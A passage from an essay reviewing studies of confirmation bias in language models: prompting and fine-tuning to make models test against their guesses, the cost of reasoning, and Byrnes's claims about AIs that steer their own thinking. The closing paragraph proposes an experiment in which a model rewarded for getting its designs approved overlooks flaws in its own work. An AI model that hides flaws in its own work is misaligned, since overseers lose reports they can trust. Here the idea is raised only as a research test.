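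| Qwen3-32B | 41% | 61% | 1,030 | 1,450 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 35% | 46% | 958 | 1,073 |
| QwQ-32B | 50% | 59% | 1,758 | 1,465 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73% | 78% | not reported | not reported |

All six models found more rules, and their average across the two techniques rose from 42 to 56 per cent. Most of them wrote more on each turn, but this didn't always make them slower overall. For example, Qwen3-32B wrote 41 per cent more per turn with the new prompt, but when it found a rule, it needed an average of 6.4 turns instead of 10.8. It therefore wrote about 17 per cent less per success.

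The five models that answered without reasoning gained much less. Think-in-Opposites raised their average success rate from 19 to 25 per cent, but the two-rule technique lowered it to 13 per cent. Instructions to look for contrary evidence seem to help only models that can work out what that evidence would be.

Testing against a guess more often didn't always help, either. Jhaveri and colleagues also gave the models a puzzle about a machine that lights up when certain objects are on it. With its reasoning on, Qwen3-32B solved 57 per cent of these puzzles under the ordinary prompt and 86 per cent with Think-in-Opposites. With its reasoning off, Think-in-Opposites again made the model test against its guesses more often, but its success rate fell from 64 to 56 per cent. The fall may be due to chance, but it is also consistent with overcorrection.

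A prompt works only while it is present, as does the instruction to consider the opposite in experiments on people. Jhaveri and colleagues therefore tried to make the effect last without the prompt. They recorded the tests that a model chose under the Think-in-Opposites prompt, then fine-tuned a copy to choose similar tests under the ordinary prompt. The copy found roughly as many rules as the original had with the Think-in-Opposites prompt. It also improved on the machine puzzle, which was not part of this training, but not as much as a model given a prompt written for that puzzle.

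In the online discussion of Herd's scripted checks, his questioner argued that if a check improved a model's performance, training should build something like it into the model. The fine-tuning described above did this quite successfully. But the weaker results on the new puzzle suggest that a check in the surrounding program could still help with unfamiliar subjects, where what the model learned in training may not carry over.

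Jhaveri and colleagues also tested whether fine-tuning had damaged other abilities. On a standard set of school mathematics problems, the fine-tuned models lost at most 2 per cent. On harder competition problems, each model could try again up to five times after learning that its answer was wrong. After fine-tuning, the proportion that Qwen3-8B eventually solved rose from 33 to 60 per cent on one set and from 30 to 40 per cent on another. For the larger Qwen3-32B, the proportion rose from 73 to 80 per cent and from 52 to 54 per cent, gains small enough to be due to chance.

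Reducing the bias had no obvious drawback in these tests, and it may have helped the models well beyond the task they trained on. But the fine-tuned models had practised on long exchanges with repeated feedback, which might have made them better at using a second attempt even if their bias hadn't changed. Researchers could test this by fine-tuning another copy on equally long exchanges that used the ordinary prompt, and then giving it the same competition problems.

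The other reason is that the hidden rules were generally broad, so it was usually useful to test examples that a guess ruled out. The same training might hurt performance in games where guesses tend to be too broad, so a fair trial would include both kinds of game.

Reasoning is the correction that uses the most computation. It nearly eliminated Qwen3-32B's gap between supporting and overturning facts in the invented-word puzzles, and Sadhu and colleagues found that it made the model more accurate overall. But in the number games, the same model wrote about 7 tokens per turn with reasoning off and about 1,030 with it on, roughly 150 times as many. That increase would be hard to justify for every trivial judgement, but easy to justify for a medical diagnosis. The extra tokens were also used for reasoning in general, and no one can say how many of them went towards correcting the bias.

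### Byrnes's dilemma and recent systems

In 2023, Byrnes named GPT-4 as an AI that couldn't steer its own thinking, and he found it hard to believe that such an AI would ever do innovative science as well as people. If a newer language model produced hundreds of apparently new mathematical results, that would seem to challenge his view.

How much it challenged him would depend on how many of the results were correct. If the model wrote its proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, any proof that passed would almost certainly be valid. But people would still have to confirm that the formal statement meant what the model claimed, and judge whether the result was new and worth having. If the model wrote its proofs in ordinary prose, people would have to find any mistakes themselves. Still, if even a tenth of the results were correct, new and interesting, it would be hard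 to maintain that language models can't do innovative mathematics.

That wouldn't necessarily refute Byrnes, because the newest systems differ from GPT-4 in the respect he cared about. Developers now use reinforcement learning to reward a model's own reasoning when it ends in a right answer. A model trained this way can try an approach, drop it and go back to check an earlier step. Byrnes counts moves like these as actions that a brain learns through reward. It therefore seems more natural to describe such a model as steering its thinking to some extent than as succeeding without steering.

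Language models only partly steer their own thinking, though. Byrnes had in mind an AI that also picks the most informative things to learn, whereas developers still choose most of what a model trains on. He could reply that the models have gained as much scientific ability as their limited steering allows. But if every AI that does good science counts as able to steer its thinking, his claim about AIs that can't steer could never turn out to be false. Testing the claim requires a measure of steering that doesn't depend on scientific success, such as how often a model abandons a failing approach without prompting.

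Byrnes predicts that these systems will be at least somewhat biased if they steer their own thinking. Several reasoning models do show a bias, including GPT-5-mini in the invented-word puzzles. But this only weakly supports his explanation. GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B, which answer without long reasoning, also favoured tests that fitted their guesses, so steering can't be the only cause. Qwen3-32B became less biased in handling new facts when it could reason, although it became more inclined to look for a "yes" in the number games.

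Byrnes can explain a small bias in these systems, since he expects an agent to correct itself where mistakes have quick consequences. A mathematical proof is either valid or invalid, and a model can have thousands of its proofs checked during training. Its reasoning should therefore be least biased in mathematics, and success there is little evidence of how it would judge a social policy or a plan whose results would take ten years to appear.

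A better test would give a model something like the widget designer's conflict. Researchers could train one copy of a model to get its designs approved and another to predict accurately whether designs would fail. They could then ask both to look for flaws in a new kind of design, rewarding them for every real flaw they found. If the first copy overlooked more flaws in its own designs than in other people's, its earlier reward would have distorted its search in the way Byrnes describes. The second copy would test Shulman's suggestion. If it judged designs fairly but couldn't produce good ones, it would show the loss of ability Byrnes expects. If it could do both, that would be evidence against his dilemma.
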